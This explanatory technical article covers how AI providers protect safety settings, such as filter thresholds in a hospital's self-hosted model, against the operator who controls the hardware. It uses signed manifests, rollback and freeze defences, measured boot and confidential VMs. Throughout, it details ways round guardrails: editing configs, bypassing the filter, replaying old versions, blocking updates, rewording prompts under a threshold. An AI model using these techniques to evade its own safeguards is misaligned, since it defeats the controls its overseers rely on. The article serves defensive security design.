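# Protecting safety-relevant settings of AI systems on hardware the operator controls

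## The settings, the operator's access and the cryptographic tools

The supplier of an AI system usually adds limits to the model, such as a filter that blocks some requests, a list of the tools the model may call, and sometimes a date after which the system stops working. When the supplier also runs the system, as with a chatbot on the web, users cannot directly reach those limits. But suppliers also ship AI systems to run on other people's machines, such as language models on a company's own servers, smaller models on phones, and driving software in cars. Whoever controls such a machine can try to read the limits, change them, restore older ones, or bypass them. Makers of games consoles and pay-television decoders have had the same problem for decades, because the protection in those devices also has to work against the owner.

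The provider supplies the AI system and sets its limits. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and controls the machine it runs on. Their interests only partly overlap. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to a template design for running licensed models on customers' premises describes the usual arrangement: the customer keeps its data in house, and the provider delivers the model encrypted, so that the customer never holds it in readable form. Some firms already work this way, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a vendor's page that names Dell with SpaceXAI, and the speech company Deepgram with the security firm Fortanix. However, NVIDIA's *Scope* for the same design places guardrails, the checks around a model's inputs and outputs, outside the design, so a provider that adopts it still has to work out how to protect the model's limits.

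### Where the settings sit

Safety-relevant settings are data that limit or steer an AI system's behaviour for safety and can be changed without retraining the model. Most are small, and many are plain text. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library that puts checks around a language model, reads them from a file named config.yml. NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* lists what the file may hold: which filters run on requests and which on answers, whether the software checks the model's tool calls, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any conversation), and numeric thresholds. For instance, the detector for personal data acts by default on anything it scores at 0.2 or more, and that threshold can be changed with a text editor.

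Other settings arrive over the network. Claude Code, a programming assistant that runs on the user's computer, fetches a settings file when it starts and every hour after that. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* gives a list of forbidden commands as an example. Here the employer writes the rules and the employee runs the tool, so the employer has the provider's role. Expiry dates and regional locks are also settings. One such lock keeps some of Tesla's driver-assistance functions off in certain countries. A provider can also train a limit into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but changing that limit requires retraining.

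A setting does nothing until a program reads it and acts on it, and that program is often separate from the model. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes the guardrails as a separate service with an address where other software can send a message to be checked without the model producing an answer. An operator who wants to get around a limit can therefore change the file that holds the threshold, the filter program that reads it, or the connection between the filter and the model.

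### A hospital that wants its old threshold back

Suppose a hospital group licenses a language model and runs it on its own servers. NVIDIA names healthcare among the regulated industries that are adopting such models. Before a request reaches the model, a classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise harmful requests) scores it between 0 and 1, and a filter blocks it if the score is at or above a threshold. The threshold was 0.60 in version 6 of the settings and is 0.30 in version 7. If a pharmacist asks how much of a sedative would kill a small child and the classifier scores the question at 0.45, version 7 blocks it, but version 6 would let it through. The same is true of every request that scores at least 0.30 but below 0.60.

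The hospital group would like version 6 back, and it need not have bad motives, because classifiers make many mistakes. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 3, a widely available safety classifier, on a public collection of chat messages. It caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. With a classifier of that quality, a stricter threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more legitimate requests from pharmacists. Whether 0.30 is the right threshold is a question for doctors and the two parties' lawyers. The technical task is only to keep it at 0.30 until the provider decides otherwise, even though the hospital group owns the machine and wants 0.60.

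### Five goals

The provider wants version 7 to be genuine, unaltered, current, secret where secrecy matters, and applied to each request. An operator can defeat the protection if any one of these properties fails, though people often group them under a word like "secure".

Settings are genuine if the provider wrote them for this installation, and unaltered if nobody has changed them since. The difference is easy to miss because one mechanism often checks both. If the hospital's administrator writes a new file, sets the threshold to 0.60, labels it version 7 and copies it to twenty servers, every copy matches the original bit for bit, so the file is unaltered, but the provider never wrote it. If the software checks the provider's file only once, at installation, and the administrator edits it the next day, the file came from the provider but has been altered. The definition of genuine includes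 "for this installation" because an attacker can also supply a trusted file that is the wrong one, as described on the *Security* page of The Update Framework, an open specification for software updates. For example, if the provider also serves a toxicology laboratory and allows it a threshold of 0.60, the provider wrote the laboratory's file and the file is up to date, but it does not belong in the hospital.

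Settings are current if the provider has not replaced them. An administrator who restores version 6 from last month's backup has a file that the provider wrote and nobody has altered. This attack, called rollback, puts back an older version that was once genuine. It suits the hospital best because it needs no forgery. The Update Framework distinguishes rollback from a freeze attack, in which the attacker keeps presenting files the machine has already received, so the machine gets no sign of a later version. A freeze would have worked equally well if the hospital had acted before version 7 reached it. A machine can stop rollback by refusing any file older than the newest it has received, provided its record of that version is secure. It can do less against a freeze. If an attacker answers all its requests, the machine may be unable to update and can at most detect that it may be missing updates.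 The framework therefore has a further rule that trust should expire unless someone renews it.

Secrecy matters more for some settings than others. If the operator reads the file and learns that the threshold is 0.30, its staff can reword a request until it scores 0.29. The request then passes even though the settings are genuine, unaltered, current and applied. Keeping the threshold secret probably helps little, though, because anyone who can send requests and see which ones pass can estimate it. A list of forbidden compounds is a better candidate for secrecy, because the list itself is informative. But secrecy can also prevent outside verification. In the scheme of Jin and colleagues, outsiders can verify that a particular guardrail ran only because its code is public, and they concede that the party under suspicion can study the same code and craft inputs that get past it.

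The last goal is to apply the settings to each request. Even if version 7 is unchanged on the disk, the hospital's own software can bypass the filter by sending requests straight to the model. Less deliberate failures also occur. According to NVIDIA, a NeMo Guardrails deployment that turns on streaming for its output checks will by default send text to the user before those checks have run. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code can open a first session while it is still fetching its settings, so the session briefly runs without them.

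Computer security has had a standard for this goal since 1972, when the Anderson Report for the US Air Force introduced the reference monitor, an abstract model of a mechanism that stands between a user and a resource and decides on access. Irvine's *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* restates the requirements that the mechanism run on every access, resist tampering, and be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests". The concept first applied to data access, but the US standards body NIST, in its glossary entry *general reference monitor concept*, extends it to any mechanism that enforces a constraint, which includes content filters.

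AI fits the requirement of smallness badly. The code that compares a score with 0.30 can be a few lines long, but the classifier that produces the score is far larger. The version of Llama Guard 3 that Jin and colleagues used has eight billion parameters. A provider can therefore hope for proof that every request went through the classifier and that the threshold decided the outcome, but not that the score was right. Handwritten rules have a milder version of this problem. A Claude Code rule that forbids the download command "curl" matches the command as the assistant normally writes it, but misses the same program when it is called by its full path. Even the part that looks provable remains unsettled in practice. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question how to enforce that filters and classifiers stay attached to models deployed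 in safety-critical settings.

### How far the operator can reach

How hard the five goals are to meet depends on what the operator can do to the machine. This access can be divided into levels, each of which normally includes the powers of the levels below it.

An ordinary user, such as a nurse at a terminal in the hospital, can run programs and change personal files and preferences. This access can be enough to defeat a protection that sits in a program the user controls. Anthropic describes its server-delivered settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a computer that the employer does not manage, a user can get around them without administrator rights. For example, the user can set a preference that points the program at a different server, and the program then skips fetching the settings. Anthropic recommends keeping the settings in files that the operating system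 protects, since the system refuses an ordinary user's edits.

That refusal does not stop somebody who controls the operating system. The hospital's IT department has administrator access, which is full control of the machine's software, including the operating system and the hypervisor, the layer that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. An administrator can overwrite the settings, replace the filter program, or read and change the memory of either while it runs, so software alone cannot protect them from this person. Hardware can help. *From Models to Services* (2026) says that a trusted execution environment (TEE), a shielded part of a processor, protects a computation from a privileged host. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the design mentioned above covers an administrator who tries to read a protected program's memory, but not physical attacks or side channels,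 which are leaks through such things as timing or power use.

Physical access is the ability to open the machine and attach equipment to its parts. With cheap equipment and some skill, a person who has this access can rewrite the chip that stores the start-up software, or put a device between the processor and its memory and record the data passing between them. Locks and guards keep tenants of a commercial data centre from getting physical access, but a hospital that runs its own servers already has it.

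The most advanced attacks use a chip laboratory, which can take the processor out of its package and examine or probe its circuits for keys. Few hospital groups would pay for that to move a threshold from 0.30 to 0.60, but a government that wanted the model itself might. Reuel and colleagues discuss packaging that shows visible damage if opened, and chips that erase their secrets when they detect an intrusion. They find little evidence on how well either works in practice, and note that AI chips are hard to enclose because of their cooling and their fast connections to one another.

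Every operator, on whatever step, also has some environment control, meaning control of the machine's power, network, clock, sensors and inputs, which requires no tampering. Under NVIDIA's design the operator can still switch the machine off, block its network or refuse to start the protected program, and the company offers no defence against that. Switching the hospital's server off does not loosen the filter, but blocking the network might, because it can keep a stricter version from arriving. The designer has to choose what the system does when it cannot fetch new settings. By default, Claude Code carries on with the last settings it fetched, or with none from the server if it has never fetched any, so an operator can freeze the settings by disconnecting the network. An option makes it refuse to start until a fresh copy arrives, but then every network fault causes an outage, which a hospital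 may find harder to accept than a software team would. Similarly, an expiry date depends on a clock that the operator may be able to set, and a regional lock depends on some signal of where the machine is.

### The cryptographic tools

A **hash** function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same value. Changing 0.30 to 0.60 in the hospital's file produces an entirely different value. A hash of software or data, recorded so that later changes can be detected, is called a measurement. When Jin and colleagues altered a line of the guardrail code in their system, the measurement did not match the expected value in any of the ten trials. But a hash involves no secret, so an administrator who edits the file can also compute the new file's hash. Comparing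 a file's hash with an expected value therefore helps only if the expected value comes from somewhere the administrator cannot write to.

A **digital signature** uses two matching keys. The provider keeps a private key and uses it to compute a signature over the hash of the settings. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce a valid one without the private key. A valid signature shows who wrote the file and that its contents had not changed at the moment of checking. It does not show that the file is the latest, because the provider's signature on an old version, such as version 6, will still verify after a newer version replaces it.

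**Symmetric encryption** scrambles data with a key, and the same key unscrambles it. Modern forms also attach a check value that reveals any change to the scrambled data. Once a file is encrypted, only the key has to stay hidden. That is easier than hiding the file, but the problem remains, because the filter on the hospital's server must have the threshold in readable form whenever it makes a comparison. An old encrypted file also still decrypts if the key has not changed.

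A **nonce** is a number used only once, generally a random one. To check which settings are in force, the provider sends a fresh nonce, which the hospital's machine must include in its signed reply. The operator cannot reuse a reply recorded last week, because it contains the wrong number. The nonce shows that the machine replied after the question was sent, but the operator may still change something a minute later. Jin and colleagues shorten the time between checks by having the hardware sign a new statement for every request, covering a hash of the request and the answer. This adds about a tenth of a second each time.

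All these checks depend on a key or a reference value that somebody could replace. If the provider's public key sits in an ordinary file, the hospital's administrator can substitute another public key and sign a file with a threshold of 0.60 using the matching private key, and every check will succeed. Another check can guard the public key, and a further one can guard that check, but the series has to end at a **root of trust**, the hardware and keys that every later check relies on and that nothing else checks. Jin and colleagues place theirs with Amazon, whose rented servers ran their experiments, so the untrusted software developer has no physical access to the machine. No outside company hosts the hospital's server, so its root of trust has to come from the maker of the processor, and it sits in a chip in the hospital's own server room.

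## Delivering settings that the machine can authenticate

The provider has to send version 7 of the hospital's settings to a server that the hospital group controls. The hospital's administrator can swap the file on the way, whether it travels over the hospital's network or on a memory stick. The provider therefore includes a manifest, a short signed description that the server can check the file against, so the delivery route doesn't have to be secure.

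### What the provider signs

The manifest for version 7 would contain the file's hash and size, the version number, an identifier for the hospital's server, and a date after which the server should stop trusting the manifest. The provider signs only the manifest, but the signature indirectly covers the file too, because a changed file would no longer match the hash. The specification of The Update Framework uses this arrangement and allows a "custom" entry, where a provider could put the server's identifier. The size is included to prevent an attacker from filling the server's disk by sending a file that never ends. The server can't compute the file's hash until it has the whole file, but it can stop downloading when it reaches the size given in the manifest.

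Who holds the signing keys also matters. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013), a plan for signing downloads from PyPI, the main public library of Python software, distinguishes online keys from offline keys. An online key is kept on the distribution server, so software can sign with it automatically, but anyone who breaks into the server can sign with it too. An offline key is stored away from that server, and signing with it takes more work. *PEP 458* also defines a threshold signature, which requires at least *t* out of *n* keys to sign (this threshold is unrelated to the filter's 0.30). If the provider requires two keys out of three, a thief or bribed employee with only one key cannot loosen the hospital's filter.

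### How the machine gets the provider's public key

The server needs the provider's public key before it can check anything. The key cannot come by the same route as the settings, because the administrator could then replace both. The Update Framework's specification requires only that the client, the program that fetches and checks updates, ship with a trusted copy of the root file, which lists the valid public keys. According to Repository Service for TUF's *TUF Client*, the developer can build the root file into the client or deliver it separately. The hospital's provider could build it into the filter software or send an engineer to install it.

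The provider also needs to replace keys, for example when an employee leaves or a laptop goes missing. It then publishes a new root file, which the client accepts only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys have signed it. If the old file requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file needs at least two signatures from the old keys and three from the new ones. A server that has been offline for a long time downloads every intermediate root file in turn and checks each against the one before, so Kuppusamy and colleagues forbid PyPI to delete old root files.

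### Enrolling the machine

The server uses the provider's public key to check that files come from the provider. It also needs a key of its own so that the provider can identify it. In a typical enrolment, a security chip in the server holds a key pair and never releases the private half. When the hospital takes delivery, the provider reads the chip's public key and sends a nonce, which the chip signs to show that it holds the private key. The provider then records that this key belongs to this hospital and that the hospital's filter threshold is 0.30.

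An administrator could cheat by generating a key pair in ordinary software and presenting the public half as the chip's. The provider would then enroll a key that the administrator could copy to any machine. To prevent this, the chip's maker can issue a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

Enrolment matters because one provider usually has many customers. If the provider signs all their settings files with the same key and the files do not name a machine, any exception it grants to one customer becomes available to all the others. The toxicology laboratory's file, with its threshold of 0.60, would pass every check on the hospital's server.

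A device identifier in the manifest prevents this only if the server's own identifier is hard to change. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026) provide checks on the vendor, the class of device and the individual device in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates*, a draft standard for small devices, but warn that these identifiers "MUST NOT be used as assertions of identity". The device only compares the number in the manifest with its own stored number. If the hospital's server keeps its number in an ordinary file, the administrator can replace it with the laboratory's number and install the laboratory's settings. The draft allows a device to store these numbers in many places, from ordinary memory to write-once memory, and an administrator cannot change a number in write-once memory with software alone.

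The provider can also encrypt each settings file so that only the enrolled chip can decrypt it. The hospital then could not use the laboratory's encrypted file, but the laboratory could still decrypt its own copy and pass on the contents, so the identifier is still necessary. Uptane, which adapts The Update Framework for cars, has two repositories, one for images (the software to be installed) and one called the Director. A provider of AI settings could divide its work similarly, with one repository holding every version it has released and another signing, for each enrolled machine, a list of what that machine should run.

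### Separate keys for separate jobs

Someone has to confirm every day or so that version 7 is still the latest, which requires an online key. If that key could also sign new settings, an attacker who broke into the provider once could produce a genuine-looking file with any threshold. The Update Framework therefore divides the signing among roles, each with its own keys. Its *Roles and metadata* describes the four roles that every installation needs. The last column of the table draws on the analysis of key theft in PEP 480, a companion to PEP 458 on Python's website. It assumes that the attacker has stolen enough keys to sign for one role and none for the others.

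| Role | What its file contains | What an attacker can do with its keys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles, and how many must sign | Everything, because the attacker can name new keys for the other roles |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file, such as the hospital's settings | Nothing yet; forged settings also need the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Nothing yet; any attack also needs the timestamp keys |
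| Timestamp | The hash and version of the current snapshot file, with a short expiry | Hide new versions until one of the other files expires |

A thief who has both the timestamp and snapshot keys can also combine files that the provider never released together. Suppose one team at the provider signs the classifier and another signs the thresholds. The provider then retrains the classifier, which now gives lower scores, and lowers the threshold to match. An attacker who combines the new classifier with the old threshold of 0.60 gets a filter that blocks very little, even though both files are genuine. The snapshot file normally prevents this because it lists which versions belong together.

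Kuppusamy and colleagues note that an attacker who has stolen PyPI's keys must also get between the user and the server. The hospital's administrator is already there because the hospital runs the network, so the provider can rely only on its keys. PyPI may have to publish a new snapshot every minute, so the plan recommends storing the online keys together, or even using one key for several roles. A thief who breaks into that server gets them all. A provider that changes its settings a few times a year can avoid this problem by keeping every key offline except the timestamp key, as the framework's specification advises.

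If a thief gets the online keys, the provider uses the root keys to publish a root file with replacements. The thief may already have signed a file with an enormous version number, such as one million, which would make the server reject the real version 8 as outdated. To prevent this, a client that follows the specification deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files when the root file replaces the keys for those roles. If a thief gets enough of the root keys, the provider has to deliver a new root file by a separate route, and the specification advises the provider to assume that the attackers have already taken over the affected machines.

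### Manifests for small devices

Controllers and sensors may have too little memory, power or connection time to handle several signed files. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called SUIT for updates to such devices. RFC 9019 describes the general architecture for these updates, and RFC 9124 sets out threats and requirements. Moran and colleagues define the manifest, a single compact binary file.

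A SUIT manifest contains commands as well as facts. The designers observed that nearly every update consists of a few operations, such as copying data, comparing a hash with an expected value, or running some code. The manifest lists these operations in order, and a small program on the device carries them out. A manifest that delivers new settings might contain commands to check the vendor and device identifiers, fetch the settings file and compare its hash. Under the draft, a manifest can update configuration, and the provider can put a few dozen bytes of it directly in the manifest. A threshold of 0.30 would fit, so the provider would not need a separate settings file.

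The draft requires the device to verify the signature before it reads any other part of the manifest, because a malformed manifest could exploit an error in the program that reads it. The device then compares the sequence number, which is SUIT's version number, with the one it already has. Next it checks that the manifest applies to this device before it fetches or installs anything. If the start-up software does the checks, it too has to verify the signature. To save energy at later starts, it may then add a check value computed with a secret key and verify that instead, provided it can protect the key. RFC 9124 adds that nobody may be able to change the manifest between checking and use, so a device needs enough protected memory to hold it.

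The IETF published RFC 9019 and RFC 9124, but the manifest format was still a draft in June 2026. The status page for an earlier version by Moran and Tschofenig (2025) listed it in the publication queue, waiting for another document it refers to.

### Model signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, produced a signing format specifically for AI models. Its podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) explains that one reason for the format is that people cannot find malicious code in a model by looking at its weights, because the code shows itself only when it runs. A customer therefore has to rely more on knowing where the model came from.

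Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the procedure. The signing software hashes every file that belongs to the model and writes the hashes and file paths into a manifest, which the publisher signs. If the hospital's config.yml is one of those files, the same signature covers the filter's settings.

The publisher can sign with an ordinary key pair, but Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing library, recommends a method without long-lived keys. The training software proves its identity, or its developer's, to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log of signing events, which the publisher can monitor for models that a dishonest employee has signed in its name. If the hospital's provider signed its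 settings files this way, it could check the log for files it never approved.

Adoption has begun, mostly among model publishers. Maruseac (2025) announced the specification in June 2025 and credited contributors from Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped with the specification, reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, is adopting it too. The software still looks young, since the page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October, labels the library "alpha". By July 2026 the project was extending the format to data sets and AI agent workflows.

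A list of paths and hashes lets the hospital's server check what the provider released, but not whether the provider has since released something newer. A provider that used model signing for settings would have to supply a version number and an expiry date in some other way, for example by distributing the signed model through The Update Framework.

### Three attacks on the hospital's server

Suppose the administrator wants the threshold back at 0.60 and, for now, can interfere only with what reaches the server. The simplest attack is to forge a file. If the administrator edits version 7 and leaves the manifest alone, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the administrator also writes a new manifest with the new hash, they cannot produce a valid signature for it, because only the provider has the private keys. The server can detect either forgery as long as it holds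 the provider's real public key.

In a replay attack, the administrator sends the server version 6 of the settings from a backup, with its original manifest. The signature, hash and device identifier all pass their checks. The server can detect the attack only from the version number, and only if it has a record that it already accepted version 7.

That record is easy to neglect. According to Arawa's *CVE-2022-29173*, a copy of the public notice about a flaw in go-tuf, a client for The Update Framework written in Go, the client ignored the files it had stored and compared each new version number with zero. Every version is higher than zero, so the check always passed.

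Even a correct client can lose its record. Tough, a client written in Rust, keeps the latest files it fetched in a directory on disk, according to its documentation on Docs.rs. An administrator can empty that directory. FINOS's *Tool release metadata*, a design for distributing programming tools, classes the stored timestamp, snapshot and targets files as disposable, and protects only the trusted root file and the record of exactly which releases are installed. That is reasonable when the machine's owner wants the latest version, but the hospital does not want it. Its server would need to keep the number somewhere the administrator cannot reset, such as a monotonic counter, which is a hardware counter that can only increase.

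A good record still leaves two ways to bring back version 6. First, a server that missed an update and still runs version 5 will accept version 6 as newer, even though version 7 exists. Second, the SUIT draft permits a device to fall back on the next newest manifest it has when the newest one fails, for instance because the software crashes. This keeps a remote sensor working after a bad update, but an operator who controls the power and the inputs may be able to make version 7 fail on purpose. Moran and colleagues acknowledge that falling back does not suit every application, and say that a trusted execution environment may instead require a new installation. A provider of safety settings should choose that stricter option or publish a corrected version under a higher number.

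In a freeze, the administrator prevents version 7 from reaching the server. The server has received nothing newer than version 6, so neither the signature nor the version number reveals a problem, and the client must rely on the expiry date. Suppose the provider signs a new timestamp file every day, each valid for seven days, and releases version 7 on 1 June. The administrator lets the server fetch the timestamp file of 31 May and then blocks the connection. When that file expires on 7 June, the client can detect that something is wrong, but it cannot distinguish an attack from a broken cable. A shorter validity period would limit the freeze further but make the hospital more dependent on its connection.

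On noticing the problem, a client that follows The Update Framework's specification abandons the update and reports a possible freeze attack, but version 6 remains in use. The client leaves the next step to the software that uses it, and the filter goes on blocking at 0.60 until that software acts. The expiry date stops the attack only if the filter program also checks the date and refuses requests after it. The SUIT draft has a command, "Use Before", that fails after a given time. A provider could include it among the commands that run whenever the device starts, but a server that nobody restarts would not run it again. Both checks need the correct date, so an operator who can turn back the server's clock can prolong the freeze.

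The expiry date also helps against replay. If the administrator wipes and reinstalls the server, the record of version 7 disappears, and the version number no longer prevents a return to version 6. But by August the last timestamp file that pointed to version 6 has long expired, so a newly installed server with the correct date rejects version 6.

### An administrator who edits the checking program

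The designers of these systems mostly planned for a different attacker. The Update Framework assumes that the client works as intended and that the attacker can answer its requests, either by intercepting the connection or by taking over a download server. Kuppusamy and colleagues suggest giving pip, the program that installs Python software, an option to switch verification off when it causes trouble. They propose the name "--unsafely-disable-package-verification", deliberately long so that users understand the danger. This option is sensible for a programmer who wants to avoid malicious downloads, but the hospital's administrator would simply use it.

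Leaving the option out does not help much, because a person with administrator access can change the checking program to accept any signature. They can also leave the checks alone, let the server accept version 7 properly, and then edit the copy that the filter reads. A signature proves where a file came from, but it does not ensure that the program checks it or uses the signed file afterwards.

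## Starting approved software and shielding it from the administrator

To stop an administrator from editing the checking program, something has to check that program too, before any of the administrator's software runs. Processor makers start this series of checks with a small program written into the chip's read-only memory at the factory. It runs first whenever the power comes on, and no later software can change it.

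### Secure boot and measured boot

A server starts in stages. The chip's fixed code loads the firmware, the start-up software stored on the main circuit board. The firmware loads a boot loader, which loads the operating system. The operating system starts the inference server (the program that runs the model), together with the filter and its settings.

With secure boot, each stage of startup checks the signature on the next one and starts it only if the signature is valid. The chip holds the public key for the first check, or a hash of that key, in write-once memory. If the hospital's administrator changes one byte of the operating system's core, the server does not start. On most servers the checks end there, so the provider would have to configure the operating system to extend them to the inference server, the filter and the settings file.

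Measured boot blocks nothing, but it keeps a record. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash to a register in a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The register holds zero when the machine starts, and software cannot write a chosen value into it. Software can only ask the chip to compute

new = H(old || H(component))

where H is the hash function, "old" is the value now in the register, and || means writing two values one after the other. The server also keeps a log of the components and their hashes. Anyone who checks the machine can run the log through the formula and see whether it leads to the value in the register.

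For example, suppose a toy hash function divides a number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The firmware has a hash of 41 and the operating system a hash of 17. The settings file contains only the text "0.30", which the function treats as 30, so the file's hash is 30. If the administrator changes the text to "0.60", one byte changes and the file's hash becomes 60.

| Component loaded | Its hash | Register with 0.30 | Register with 0.60 |
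|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 41 | 0041 gives 41 | 0041 gives 41 |
| Operating system | 17 | 4117 gives 43 | 4117 gives 43 |
| Settings file | 30 or 60 | 4330 gives 62 | 4360 gives 92 |

The register ends at 62 with the provider's file and at 92 with the edited one. A change earlier in the startup sequence also alters the final value. If the firmware's hash were 42 instead of 41, the register would end at 71. The order matters too, since loading the settings before the operating system would give 88. The toy function has only 97 possible values, so the administrator could easily restore the expected value by loading one more file with a hash of 77, which would bring 92 back to 62. With a 256-bit hash, nobody knows how to find such a file.

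### Why boot checks are not enough on a general-purpose server

Secure boot suits a games console because its maker chooses all the system software and gives the owner no administrator account. A hospital server has to run whatever operating system the hospital buys, so the hospital can usually add signing keys to the firmware's list or switch secure boot off in a menu. Measured boot would record the change but not prevent it.

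The bigger problem comes after the server has started, because the operating system that passed every check is designed to carry out its administrator's commands. The hospital's administrator can log in, use an ordinary debugging tool to find 0.30 in the filter's memory, and overwrite it with 0.60. This loads no new component, so the register's value does not change.

The provider could approve only operating systems that have no administrator account. The hospital could then not install its own backup, monitoring or security software. The provider would also need a list of correct register values for every combination of firmware and drivers that its customers use, and each update would add to the list. Such a locked system may be acceptable on a separate machine that the hospital buys for the model, but it is harder to accept on a server that does other work.

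### Confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine that runs inside a trusted execution environment. It lets the administrator keep control of the server without controlling the AI system. The provider builds it with a small operating system, the inference server, the filter and the settings, and gives the hospital no login. The hospital's hypervisor starts it alongside the hospital's other software, but the processor shields the virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor.

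According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary encryption key. A circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts data going to the memory chips and decrypts it coming back. An administrator who dumps this memory from the host therefore gets only scrambled data and can no longer find 0.30 with the debugging tool. The provider still has to trust the processor, its maker's firmware and the software inside the virtual machine, but not the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the people who run them.

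The technology was first aimed at companies that rent cloud servers and do not want the cloud operator to read their data. Here the provider is in the position of the company renting the server, and the hospital is in the position of the cloud operator. The hospital also has physical access to the hardware, which makes attacks on the memory bus and the power supply possible.

The filter and the model both have to run inside the shielded environment, or the administrator can still bypass the filter. If the only network connection into that environment leads to the filter, no software on the host can reach the model without going through it.

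### What happens at launch

Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). A launch goes roughly as follows:

1. While the server boots, the processor verifies Intel's signature on the TDX module, a small program that manages the protected virtual machines. It then loads the module into memory that the hypervisor cannot access.
2. The hypervisor asks the module to create a virtual machine. The processor generates an encryption key for it and never reveals the key to software.
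3. The hypervisor supplies the initial contents, normally the virtual machine's own firmware, one page of memory at a time. The module copies each page into encrypted memory and adds its address and contents to a measurement.
4. The hypervisor declares the contents complete. The module fixes the measurement, and only then can the virtual machine run.
5. The virtual machine's firmware loads the operating system, which loads the filter and its settings. At each stage the software inside extends one of four further registers, using the same formula as measured boot.

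In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, a separate security processor in the same package does the module's job. The hypervisor first sends it a policy for the new virtual machine, which specifies settings such as whether the host may debug it. The security processor creates a key, encrypts the initial pages and adds them to a launch measurement. A table in memory records which virtual machine owns each page, and the main processor checks this table to stop the host from writing to a virtual machine's pages or swapping them around. Before the virtual machine starts, the hypervisor can give the security processor a block, signed by the virtual machine's owner, that contains the expected measurement. If the actual measurement differs, the security processor stops the launch.

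The hypervisor can also leave that block out, so the provider cannot rely on it alone. AMD's design has no equivalent of Intel's four further registers, but the provider can instead put the hashes of the operating system, filter and settings in the initial contents, so that the launch measurement covers them indirectly.

Neither processor can check whether 0.30 is the right threshold, so an administrator can start a virtual machine built with a threshold of 0.60, and it will get the same encryption as the provider's. The same is true of a virtual machine in debug mode, whose memory the host can read. But the hardware records both the measurement and the debug setting, and the provider can demand a signed copy of them, called an attestation report, before releasing the model's decryption key.

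The shielding has also had flaws. Gu and colleagues list a series of attacks on both designs, published between 2022 and 2026. In one of them, Heckler, the host breaks into the virtual machine by sending it malicious interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and deal with an event. Another, CacheWarp, resets selected parts of the virtual machine's state. The makers fix such flaws by updating firmware and microcode (the processor's internal instructions), but at the hospital the administrator installs the updates. The provider therefore needs to know which version is running and refuse old ones.

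### Extending the shield to the GPU

Most of the arithmetic in a large language model runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. A confidential virtual machine can encrypt a file before sending it to a disk, which only has to store it, but a GPU needs the model and the prompts in readable form to compute with them. NVIDIA added a confidential computing mode to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

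The company has published little about how the mode works. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced it together from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100 attached to an AMD server. They released the analysis in 2025 as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* and presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference MLSys in 2026.

The GPU has its own secure boot. A small processor inside it checks NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware before starting it, so the host cannot install altered firmware. The driver in the virtual machine then negotiates a shared secret with the GPU, and both derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The virtual machine also checks a signed report from the GPU to detect whether the host has attached a fake or tampered GPU.

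The virtual machine encrypts each prompt and places it in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host can read. The GPU copies the encrypted prompt and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. Answers return the same way. Each channel advances a counter with every message, so a message that the host records and resends does not decrypt correctly.

A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from accessing the protected region and most of the control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error, while the remaining 1,042 reads still returned a nonzero value. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do, and the researchers ask the company to explain why they have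 to stay readable.

The GPU's protection depends on the virtual machine's, because the virtual machine holds the keys and can configure the GPU. An attack like Heckler that gets inside the virtual machine therefore defeats both protections.

### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues identified six paths by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the path for control instructions, the driver encrypts the content of each instruction but leaves the queue's bookkeeping data readable, including the message addresses and the next read and write positions. An attacker only has to search memory for a location that contains its own address to find the table of addresses, because the table's first entry is its own address.

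The hospital's administrator could use this information to track when the driver sends instructions to the GPU. The administrator could also alter the positions in the queue, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder instructions. Gu and colleagues therefore call this a partial loss of integrity and recommend encrypting the bookkeeping too.

They found smaller leaks on other paths. Large memory transfers take measurably longer than small ones, so timing hints at their size. The commands that erase GPU memory are signed but not encrypted, and the signal that the erasure has finished has no protection. These weaknesses mainly expose how the GPU is being used, and none would let the administrator read the threshold or change it to 0.60.

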